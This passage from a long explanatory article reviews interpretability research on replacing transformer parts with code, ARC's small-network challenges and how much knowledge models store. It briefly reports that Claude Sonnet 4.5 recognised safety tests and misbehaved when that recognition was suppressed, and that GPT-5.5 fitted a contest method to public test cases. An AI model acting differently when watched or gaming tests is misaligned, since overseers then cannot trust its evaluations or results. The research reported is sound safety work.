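    table[:, 0] = 1          # every token reads only from the first
    return table
```

Hayes and colleagues ran four models on simple children's stories and recorded the tables. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, a summary of the head's strongest connections across several sentences and asked for a Python function to predict the table for new sentences. The function could call standard language software, for example to find the grammatical role of a word. They tested the function, showed Claude the function's best and worst predictions, asked for one revision and kept the better version. This gave them 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

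They scored each program by its overlap with the real table. The score adds up the smaller of the two numbers in every cell, adds up the larger, and divides the first total by the second. Here is an invented head reading "Tom ran home", next to the program above:

| Token | Head's shares (Tom, ran, home) | Program's shares (Tom, ran, home) | Sum of smaller | Sum of larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
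| ran | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| home | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The totals are 2.5 and 3.5, so the overlap is 71%. That is lower than the fraction of available shares the program put in the right place, which is 2.5 of 3, or 83%. But the overlap is raised by the first row, which matches automatically because "Tom" can only read from itself. Without that row, the overlap would be 60%.

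The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B. An appendix gives lower averages for the first two, 61% and 67%, without explaining the difference. The fourth model, BERT, did worse. It reads text in both directions, so its heads have more positions to attend to.

These averages use the best-fitting program for each head, which was rarely the one Claude wrote for it. In TinyLlama, a program written for a different head fitted better in 99.9% of cases. The programs written for the heads themselves had an average overlap of only 28%. Claude therefore often misjudged the head it was looking at, and much of the fit came from searching the whole collection of programs afterward.

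Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on the same kind of stories they had used to create the programs. They also found no significant drop in scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering science, everyday reasoning and similar subjects, with up to 30–40% of the heads replaced. However, each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points would be hard to detect.

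### How many of these heads were doing anything?

Many of the best-fitting programs read mainly from the first token, especially in the early layers of GPT-2. Attention heads that do this are often idle. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it always has to attend to something. But the first token's value vector is often close to zero, so a head that puts nearly all its attention there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

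In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for idle attention heads in 14 models. The most reliable way to find them was to measure the size of each head's output. The researchers chose which heads to switch off separately for each input. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original.

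The overlap score doesn't measure whether a program captures the useful part of a head. In the example above, suppose that the value vector of "Tom" is zero. At "home", the real head returns 0.1 times the value vector of "ran" plus 0.3 times the value vector of "home". The program returns zero, which has the same effect as deleting the head, even though its overlap is 71%.

Hayes and colleagues therefore also deleted heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, after which the programs did better. The two differed even less on the benchmarks, where their scores were almost the same until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, had been replaced or deleted.

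Another control replaced heads with programs of the wrong type, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. This is weaker evidence for the right programs than the comparison with deletion, because a wrong program can make an idle head copy information that the model never needed, which is worse than deleting the head.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. The benchmark results don't support this conclusion, because simply deleting the heads worked nearly as well over much of this range in two of the models. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama do show that the programs capture something the models use. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the first heads they replaced could probably have been removed with little effect, and that many of the high-scoring programs are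 simple.

Even a perfect program of this kind would leave much of the head unexplained. If "home" reads from "ran", learned matrices still determine which information about "ran" moves across. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe this part too, by extracting rules for the features in the output of GPT-2 small's heads. As an illustration, they give a rule that makes "English" more likely when a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", and another that blocks this if the city is Montreal.

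About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most of the features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. Blocking rules were common even in the first layer, and they are easy to miss because people usually look at texts where a feature is active. But the researchers tested only whether the rules predicted when a feature would be active. They didn't run the model with rules in place of heads.

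A single head may also be the wrong unit to replace. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simpler pieces, each with a narrow role. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every piece that helped determine which tokens attend to which had weights in more than one head. A program for one head would then describe only part of each of several computations.

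### Formulas for MLP layers

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to a model's arithmetic, aiming to make the model faster. They worked with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each of its MLP layers expands a vector of 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and shrinks it back, using about 41 million weights.

Symbolic regression can't search for formulas with 1,536 inputs, because the number of possible formulas grows too fast. Tan and colleagues first compressed the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Their replacement for a layer works in three steps:

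1. It compresses the 1,536 inputs to 32 numbers.
2. Eight formulas each calculate one output from those 32 numbers.
3. It expands the eight outputs to 1,536 numbers and adds them to the residual stream.

The tables for compressing and expanding hold about 61,000 numbers, so the replacement is several hundred times smaller than the layer.

Tan and colleagues fitted a replacement for each layer separately and ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose. They then replaced more and more layers, starting with the least damaging. For comparison, they skipped the same layers altogether. They also ran the original layers between compressed inputs and outputs, to measure the damage from compression alone. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text, which came from Wikipedia. The table shows how far it rose and how much faster the model ran:

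| Layers replaced | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression alone | Rise with layers skipped | Speed gain, formulas | Speed gain, skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 30.5% |

When formulas replaced four layers, they avoided only about a third of the damage caused by skipping those layers. Nearly all the extra speed came from removing the layers, since the formulas take very little time to run.

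Most of the loss came from the compression. The original layers did no better than the formulas when they were limited to the same compressed inputs and outputs, and with many layers they did much worse. This is probably because Tan and colleagues fitted the formulas to compressed inputs, while the original layers were never trained on them.

The second layer of the model was an exception. Compression alone raised perplexity by about 5 there, but the formulas raised it by almost 2,000. In the first layer, both raised it by around 100. The results in the table don't include these two layers because they ranked last.

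PCA may also keep the wrong information, because the directions that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that later layers use. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar mismatch in Google's Gemma 3 4B between how closely a replacement matches a layer's output and how well it preserves the model's predictions. They kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer, added a small trained correction, and compared the result with a transcoder, a wider imitation of the layer in which only a few units are active at a time. The transcoder came closer to the layer's output, but the reduced layer changed the model's predictions less.

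Tan and colleagues' measurements support their conclusion that models with one to four replaced layers offer some of the best combinations of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. They conclude the same for five to seven replaced layers, but their measurements don't support this. With five layers replaced, Qwen had a perplexity of 14.21. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had the same perplexity without any replacements and processed 14% more tokens per second. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently, but it suggests that a smaller model is often the simpler choice.

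The timings also come from reading existing text in blocks of about 1,000 tokens. The gain might differ when a model writes an answer, because memory then limits its speed. Replacing four layers reduced memory use by 10.7%.

### Descriptions in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of the research group EleutherAI replaced part of a layer with plain English. They chose the MLP in the sixth of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at a time, to imitate the MLP. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, based on texts in which the feature was active.

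To run the rewritten layer, they gave Llama 3 8B a feature's description and a text, and asked how strongly the text's last token matched the description, from 0 to 9. They repeated this for all 32,768 features, kept the 32 highest results and used the transcoder's learned vectors to turn them into the layer's output. The English descriptions therefore replaced only the step that determines which features are active. Testing 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions.

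With the rewritten layer, the model's loss rose to the level of an earlier version of Pythia that had seen only 10–15% of its training text. Setting the layer's output to zero had a similar effect. The transcoder caused part of the increase, since even with its true features, the loss matched that of a version trained on about 25% of the text.

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing only some of the features. When they started with the features that had the best descriptions, the model did slightly better than when they set the same features to zero, but it did worse when they picked features at random.

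The main problem was false alarms. On average, Llama correctly identified inactive features about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, that error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms per token, when only 32 features should be active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would produce more than 300 false alarms per token.

Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by adjusting each feature's predictions to match how often it is actually active. The average feature is active on about one token in 1,000, so the adjustment sets all but the highest 0.1% of its predictions to zero. Without this step, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. But the adjustment also removed many correct predictions, because Llama often gave its highest scores to the wrong tokens.

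If a feature is active only on the names of record labels, the description "words about music" is wrong about most musical words. It can still look right to someone who reads ten examples containing "band", "song" and "guitar". Running the description inside the model exposes this error, which a list of matching examples doesn't show.

Later work at Anthropic describes whole internal vectors instead of individual features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the released versions recover 75–80% of the variation in the vectors. But as the rebuilt vectors improved during training,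 the descriptions contained more unsupported claims.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a reason why a good reconstruction can come with a bad explanation. A description might mention that a vector occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify and rebuild the vector, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

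### Readable or fast

None of these replacements is both easy to read and able to run with little compute. The Python programs are readable, and they replace a head's query and key calculations. But the head still needs its other matrices, and some programs have to analyze the grammar of the text first. The English descriptions are even easier to read, but using them for a single token takes 32,768 runs of a model 50 times larger than Pythia-160M.

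The formulas for Qwen save time but explain very little. Each of their 32 inputs is a mixture of 1,536 unnamed numbers, so a reader can't understand even a short formula without first finding out what its inputs represent.

When the goal is speed, replacing a part with code should also be compared with deleting it, because deletion saves more time than any replacement if the model can do without the part. A replacement is worthwhile only if the part does something useful and the code does it well enough. So far, the clearest cases are some of the attention heads in GPT-2 and Llama.

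### Why errors accumulate

Damage grows quickly as more parts are replaced. The next table shows how much Qwen's perplexity rose when Tan and colleagues replaced several layers together, alongside the sum of the rises when they replaced the same layers one at a time. The one-at-a-time figures come from a different sample of text, but this makes little difference.

| Layers replaced | Sum of separate rises | Rise when replaced together |
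|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.55 |
| 7 | 3.21 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 4.86 | 19.72 |

Part of the reason is that each increase in loss multiplies perplexity instead of adding to it. But the loss also rose by more than the sum of the separate increases. For ten layers, that sum is about 0.45, while the actual increase was 1.04.

The rest comes from layers receiving inputs that are already wrong. Suppose one layer should output 3 but its replacement outputs 3.1. If the next layer squares its input, it produces 9.61 instead of 9, so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.61. If that next layer is also a replacement, it adds its own error, which may be larger than usual because it wasn't fitted to inputs like these.

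Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much replacing MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss of a four-layer language model. They trained a transcoder for each layer separately, using the original model's inputs to that layer. Replacing a single layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on the number of active features. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, somewhat more than four times as much.

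Training the replacements together reduces the total error. When each transcoder learned to work with the imperfect outputs of the earlier ones, replacing all four layers raised the loss by as little as 0.32. But when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the same transcoders correct inputs, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. The transcoders had learned to correct one another's mistakes, so none of them was a faithful copy of its own layer. This is acceptable for someone who only wants a working model, but the individual transcoders are misleading as explanations of the layers they replace.

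Errors don't always build up this way. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that its replacements' internal errors did not accumulate beyond what was visible in the final output, and that later replacements did not seem to compensate for earlier ones. But their task was easier, because they started from a base model's own layers and only had to reproduce how further training for reasoning had changed them.

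Replacing every MLP layer in a model like Qwen would require much more accurate replacements. Suppose we allow the loss to rise by 0.1 in total, which would increase perplexity from 10.8 to about 11.9. Even if the errors of the 28 layers added up without compounding, each replacement would have to add less than 0.004 on average. The least damaging replacement that Tan and colleagues found added 0.04.

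## How hard is it to understand even a tiny network completely?

Researchers can't yet replace much of a language model with code, partly because language models are large and combine thousands of abilities. But researchers also can't fully explain some networks with only a few hundred parameters. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on explaining neural networks mathematically, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC's researchers more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and did not succeed.

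Both of these are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One line of Python does this without errors:

```
position = sorted(range(len(x)), key=lambda i: x[i])[-2]
```

For the list 3, 9, 7 it returns 2, the position of the 7 when counting starts at 0.

### What counts as an explanation

Huang and colleagues tested their extracted programs by comparing the programs' answers with the original network's. ARC instead requires an explanation to give a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's accuracy, which is worked out from the weights rather than from test examples. The estimate doesn't have to be a proof, and it can be very crude. For example, if we know only that a network chooses among ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10%.

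In one of its two tests, ARC compares these estimates with random sampling, which runs the network on random lists and counts the right answers. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random lists typically give a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy. A good mechanistic estimate should come at least as close with the same amount of computation. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many variants of the network.

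Sampling is a good way to estimate ordinary accuracy but a poor way to estimate how often rare events happen. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million tests. ARC ultimately wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts bits of surprise. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 2 carries one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 8 carries three. The total includes the surprise in every check the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If training had picked the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, the limit would be 10 bits. A table listing the network's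 answer to every input does badly because each entry adds surprise.

### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and reads two numbers. Its task is to pick the second-largest, which here is the smaller of the two, and it picks the wrong one about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-picked weights that makes no errors. It is the easier one to follow:

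```
a, b = relu(x0), relu(-x0)         # relu turns negative numbers into 0
a, b = relu(x1 - a + b), relu(a - b - x1)
scores = [a - b, b - a]            # the higher score wins
```

Given 3 and 5, the first line sets `a` to 3 and `b` to 0. The second sets `a` to 5 − 3 = 2 and leaves `b` at 0, since 3 − 5 is negative. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3. In general, `a` ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and `b` as the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

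The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights are less tidy. Imagine every pair of inputs as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first number across and the second number up. The network's weights divide the sheet into six wedges that meet at the center. Within each wedge, the second score minus the first is

p × (first number) − q × (second number)

where p and q are positive and fixed for that wedge. The answer should change on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal, and comparing p with q is enough to show that the network is always right there. The diagonal runs through the other two wedges. In those, the network is exactly right only if p equals q, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048.

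This small mismatch tilts the line where the network changes its answer. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, or 1/2,048 in total. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the center, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly once in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

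The surprise comes from these checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Whether p or q is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That p and q agree to one part in 2,048, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Agreement that close would happen by chance about once in 2,048 times, which is 11 bits of surprise for each wedge. Almost no surprise remains afterward, because the estimate is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to bring p and q together. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, and that judgment is the weakest part of the standard, even for a network this small.

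### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate. Checking every region one by one soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries so that one check could cover several similar regions. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling.

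The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. After each number, its neurons could be on or off in up to 65,536 combinations, and the possibilities multiply over the ten steps. ARC therefore looked for neurons with a recognizable job. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to keep track of the largest number so far. For each new number `x`, they do approximately this:

```
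n2, n4 = n2 + n4, relu(x - n2 - n4)
```

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it:

| New number | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum (largest so far) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that.

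Computing the maximum with each number left out in turn is useful for this task. In the list 3, 9, 7, the maximum stays 9 without the 3 or the 7 but falls to 7 without the 9. The fall shows where the largest number is, and the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten such maxima and is 99% accurate.

### A better program or the learned one?

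The hand-built network is more accurate than the trained one and much easier to understand, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons and can't hold all ten maxima in the same way. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. Most of the 11 neurons ARC had not explained are densely connected to the others. Its descriptions of the five it did explain are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

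Neither the hand-built network nor the line of Python shows which lists make up the 4.7% that the trained network gets wrong.

A trained network may not contain the rule its designers had in mind. In a challenge set by the researcher Stephen Casper, contestants had to recover the hidden rule used to label a transformer's training data and the mechanism the transformer used. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023) explains the mechanism but not the rule. It argues that the transformer never learned the rule, so recovering the rule from it would be intractable.

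### Attempts since January 2026

ARC challenged others to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Nobody seems to have managed it as of December 2026, though commenters on the forum version of the post made some progress. One found a formula that explained about 99% of the variation in the inputs to four of the neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Most of the other neurons remained unexamined.

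When Martin Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. The network also seemed to encode its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. Another commenter asked whether this analysis could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane posted further analysis but wasn't sure it was what the commenter had asked for.

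ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a stack of MLP layers with random weights, without running the network. The method starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run. According to the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), this is because a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

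The method works because the values inside a wide random network nearly follow a bell curve, so the method only has to track small departures from that curve. Training can create larger and more specific departures. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next part is to update the estimate after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC's earlier post *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks.

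In June 2026, ARC announced a contest for better estimates of random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. One contestant left almost all of the research to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which tried 69 ideas that failed. For networks with 32 layers, their best method based purely on calculation had about 17 times the squared error of a method that also used sampling. One sudden improvement in the score came from GPT-5.5 fitting the method to the public test cases. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give less weight to opaque code that a language model has optimized, because that prize is meant to improve understanding.

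The contest doesn't cover the 432-parameter network, and nobody has publicly reported a serious attempt on it with the strongest AI models of late 2026. The lack of a solution is therefore weak evidence about what those models could do.

### What complexity theory says

Much of the work on larger networks involves searching for small circuits. A network with 1,000 parts has 2^1000 possible circuits, far too many to test. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for many basic versions of this problem, no method can be both fast and correct on every network, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. In practice, researchers use approximations, and the circuit they find can depend heavily on how they measure performance and where they set the threshold (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*,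 2025).

Explaining a single decision can be just as hard. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proved that, unless P = NP, no reasonable method for approximating its version of that problem is fast in every case.

These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Training has a similar theoretical barrier. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a theorem by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three simple neurons can fit a given set of examples. Developers can still train networks with billions of weights because they need good weights for the data they have, not a method guaranteed to work on all possible data. Finding circuits may also be feasible in practice, but the success of training doesn't prove it.

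The problem also becomes easier if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest possible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two input bits, x and y. Its six parts compute y, x, x, x ⊕ y, x ⊕ y and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always y. Several circuits give the same output:

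- The first part alone, y, is the smallest.
- The second and fourth parts give x ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y. Neither can be removed, although a smaller circuit exists elsewhere.
- The first three parts give y ⊕ x ⊕ x = y. Removing any one of them changes the output, but removing both copies of x doesn't.

A circuit from which no single part can be removed is fairly quick to find. The software tries removing one part at a time, leaves out any part whose removal does no harm, and repeats until no single part can go. The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of parts, instead of doubling with each additional part. For small image-recognition networks, Hadad and colleagues also proved that their circuits agreed with the full network across a range of inputs. Circuits chosen by sampling could stop agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input.

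The hardness of the search doesn't explain ARC's difficulty, however, because sixteen neurons have only 65,536 subsets and a computer could test them all. But if removing almost any neuron does serious damage, as Keane found, the smallest circuit is nearly the whole network, so finding it explains very little.

### Complete or partial understanding?

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is still worth pursuing. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team had given up on complete reverse engineering and turned to partial tools for specific safety problems.

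*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons why language models are hard to understand completely. Replacing a model's internal vectors with readable features still causes significant errors, which show no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part did. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use other software, so the procedure to explain is much longer.

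The essay's main example of the alternative is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognizing them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal vectors associated with this recognition, without needing to know how the rest of the model worked. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

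Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which can mislead the programmer. He also argues that a full understanding would be more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give some warning before a safety method stops working. He concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, but he considers those tests a good way to measure progress.

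*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes the related complaint that if each method has to beat simple alternatives on a practical task, researchers will keep the methods that do well on the task, whether or not they lead to any understanding. Nanda's team doesn't want work on complete reverse engineering to stop, though. It calls this work one bet among several and wants to judge it by practical results too.

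Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that everything a network does very likely has an explanation. He also hopes that finding the explanation needn't be much harder than training the network, but he puts the odds of this below even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Software would search for the explanations, much as training searches for weights, so the explanations might predict a network's failures without being readable. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

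AlgZoo suggests that complete understanding of language models by ARC's standard is a long way off, since they have millions of times as many parameters as the networks it covers. But algorithm extraction doesn't have to meet that standard, because a program that reproduces all of a network's answers is faithful even if nobody can calculate its accuracy without running it. Huang and colleagues worked with networks much larger than ARC's and extracted programs that passed their looser test.

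A reply to Gao's essay raises the more basic objection that AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't fully solve this, because a person would still have to check that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer.

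## How much of a language model is stored knowledge, not procedure?

Much of the detail inside a language model consists of facts, which limit how short a program can be. A rule for carrying digits works for every sum, but no rule gives the year a particular museum opened. Li calculates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that recording the year takes about 9 bits if it could be any from 1500 to 2025. A program that gives the year must contain those bits. A full rewrite of a language model would therefore need data as well as code.

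### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people to measure how many facts a network can store. Each person had a randomly chosen name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Choosing among 2 pronouns, 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers gives 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. Because the choices were random, a network could not work them out and had to store them.

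The researchers turned these details into short biographies and trained networks of up to half a billion parameters on them. They then measured the probability each network gave to the right details. If a network gave all of a person's details a probability of 1, they counted the full 47.6 bits for that person. If it gave the right combination a probability of 1 in 8, they subtracted 3 bits. As the number of people grew, the total peaked at 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter, whatever the network's size or shape. Networks without MLP layers came close to this figure, so attention layers can store facts too.

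At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits of knowledge, or 2 gigabytes. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in those 2 gigabytes.

But the figure of 2 bits applies only if the model meets each fact about 1,000 times in training, in any wording. Less practice, coarser weights or a lot of useless text all reduce it. The last column extends their results to 8 billion parameters, a size they didn't test:

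| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact, 8-bit or 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 GB |
| 1,000 exposures, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 1 GB |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 0.05 GB |
| The same mixture, with a label on the useful text | 0.5 | 0.5 GB |

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, by training small networks on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained network gives every token in a sequence a probability of one half, 64 bits of uncertainty remain, and the network has stored the other 640. They added more sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. Using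 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The result depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorized random labels. All three figures also come from networks that had little to learn except the data, so they show how much a network can hold, not how an ordinary model divides its weights between facts and procedures.

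Language models are ordinarily trained on far more text than they could store. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorized individual passages until they reached their storage capacity. When trained on even more text, they memorized less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones.

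Li provides evidence that facts and skills behave differently in real models. He asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. On ordinary benchmarks, small models have been catching up fast with older large ones. But among models of a given size, factual recall scores rose over time only about a tenth as fast as that trend would predict, and even that small rise could be due to chance.

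Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably exaggerates the link with model size. This filter matters less for the comparison over time, which is the better evidence that training can compress skills but can't compress obscure facts.

### How far do word counts go?

A model's grammar and phrasing might also be partly data, stored as counts of which words follow which. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a similar run in the training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how often such rules choose the same next token as a transformer.

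His rules use up to seven of the latest tokens. A rule keeps each token, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed those exact words. Another drops "tired" and looks up "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and looks up "the", any token, and then "dog".

The transformer had 160 million parameters and had trained on simple children's stories. At each position in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the two had the same top choice:

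| Tokens of context | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rule of any kind | 30% | 54% | 69% | 78% |
| Closest rule that keeps the latest tokens unchanged | 30% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| One fixed procedure | 30% | 49% | 55% | 57% |

A different measure of closeness raised the best result to 79%. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These high figures depend on picking from hundreds of rules after seeing the transformer's prediction. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. The fixed procedure in the last row could run without the transformer, because it always uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training text. It agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time, and allowing runs of seven tokens instead of five added only two points. It also needs counts from 480 million tokens of stories,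 so it is a very large table rather than a short program.

The rules fitted the transformer's predictions best where transformers trained on the same stories in a different order agreed with one another, and worse where a prediction depended on more of the story. Late in training, the transformer's predictions moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. Nguyen expects literal word counts to fail on requests such as one for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which require more abstract patterns.

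### Taking the facts out

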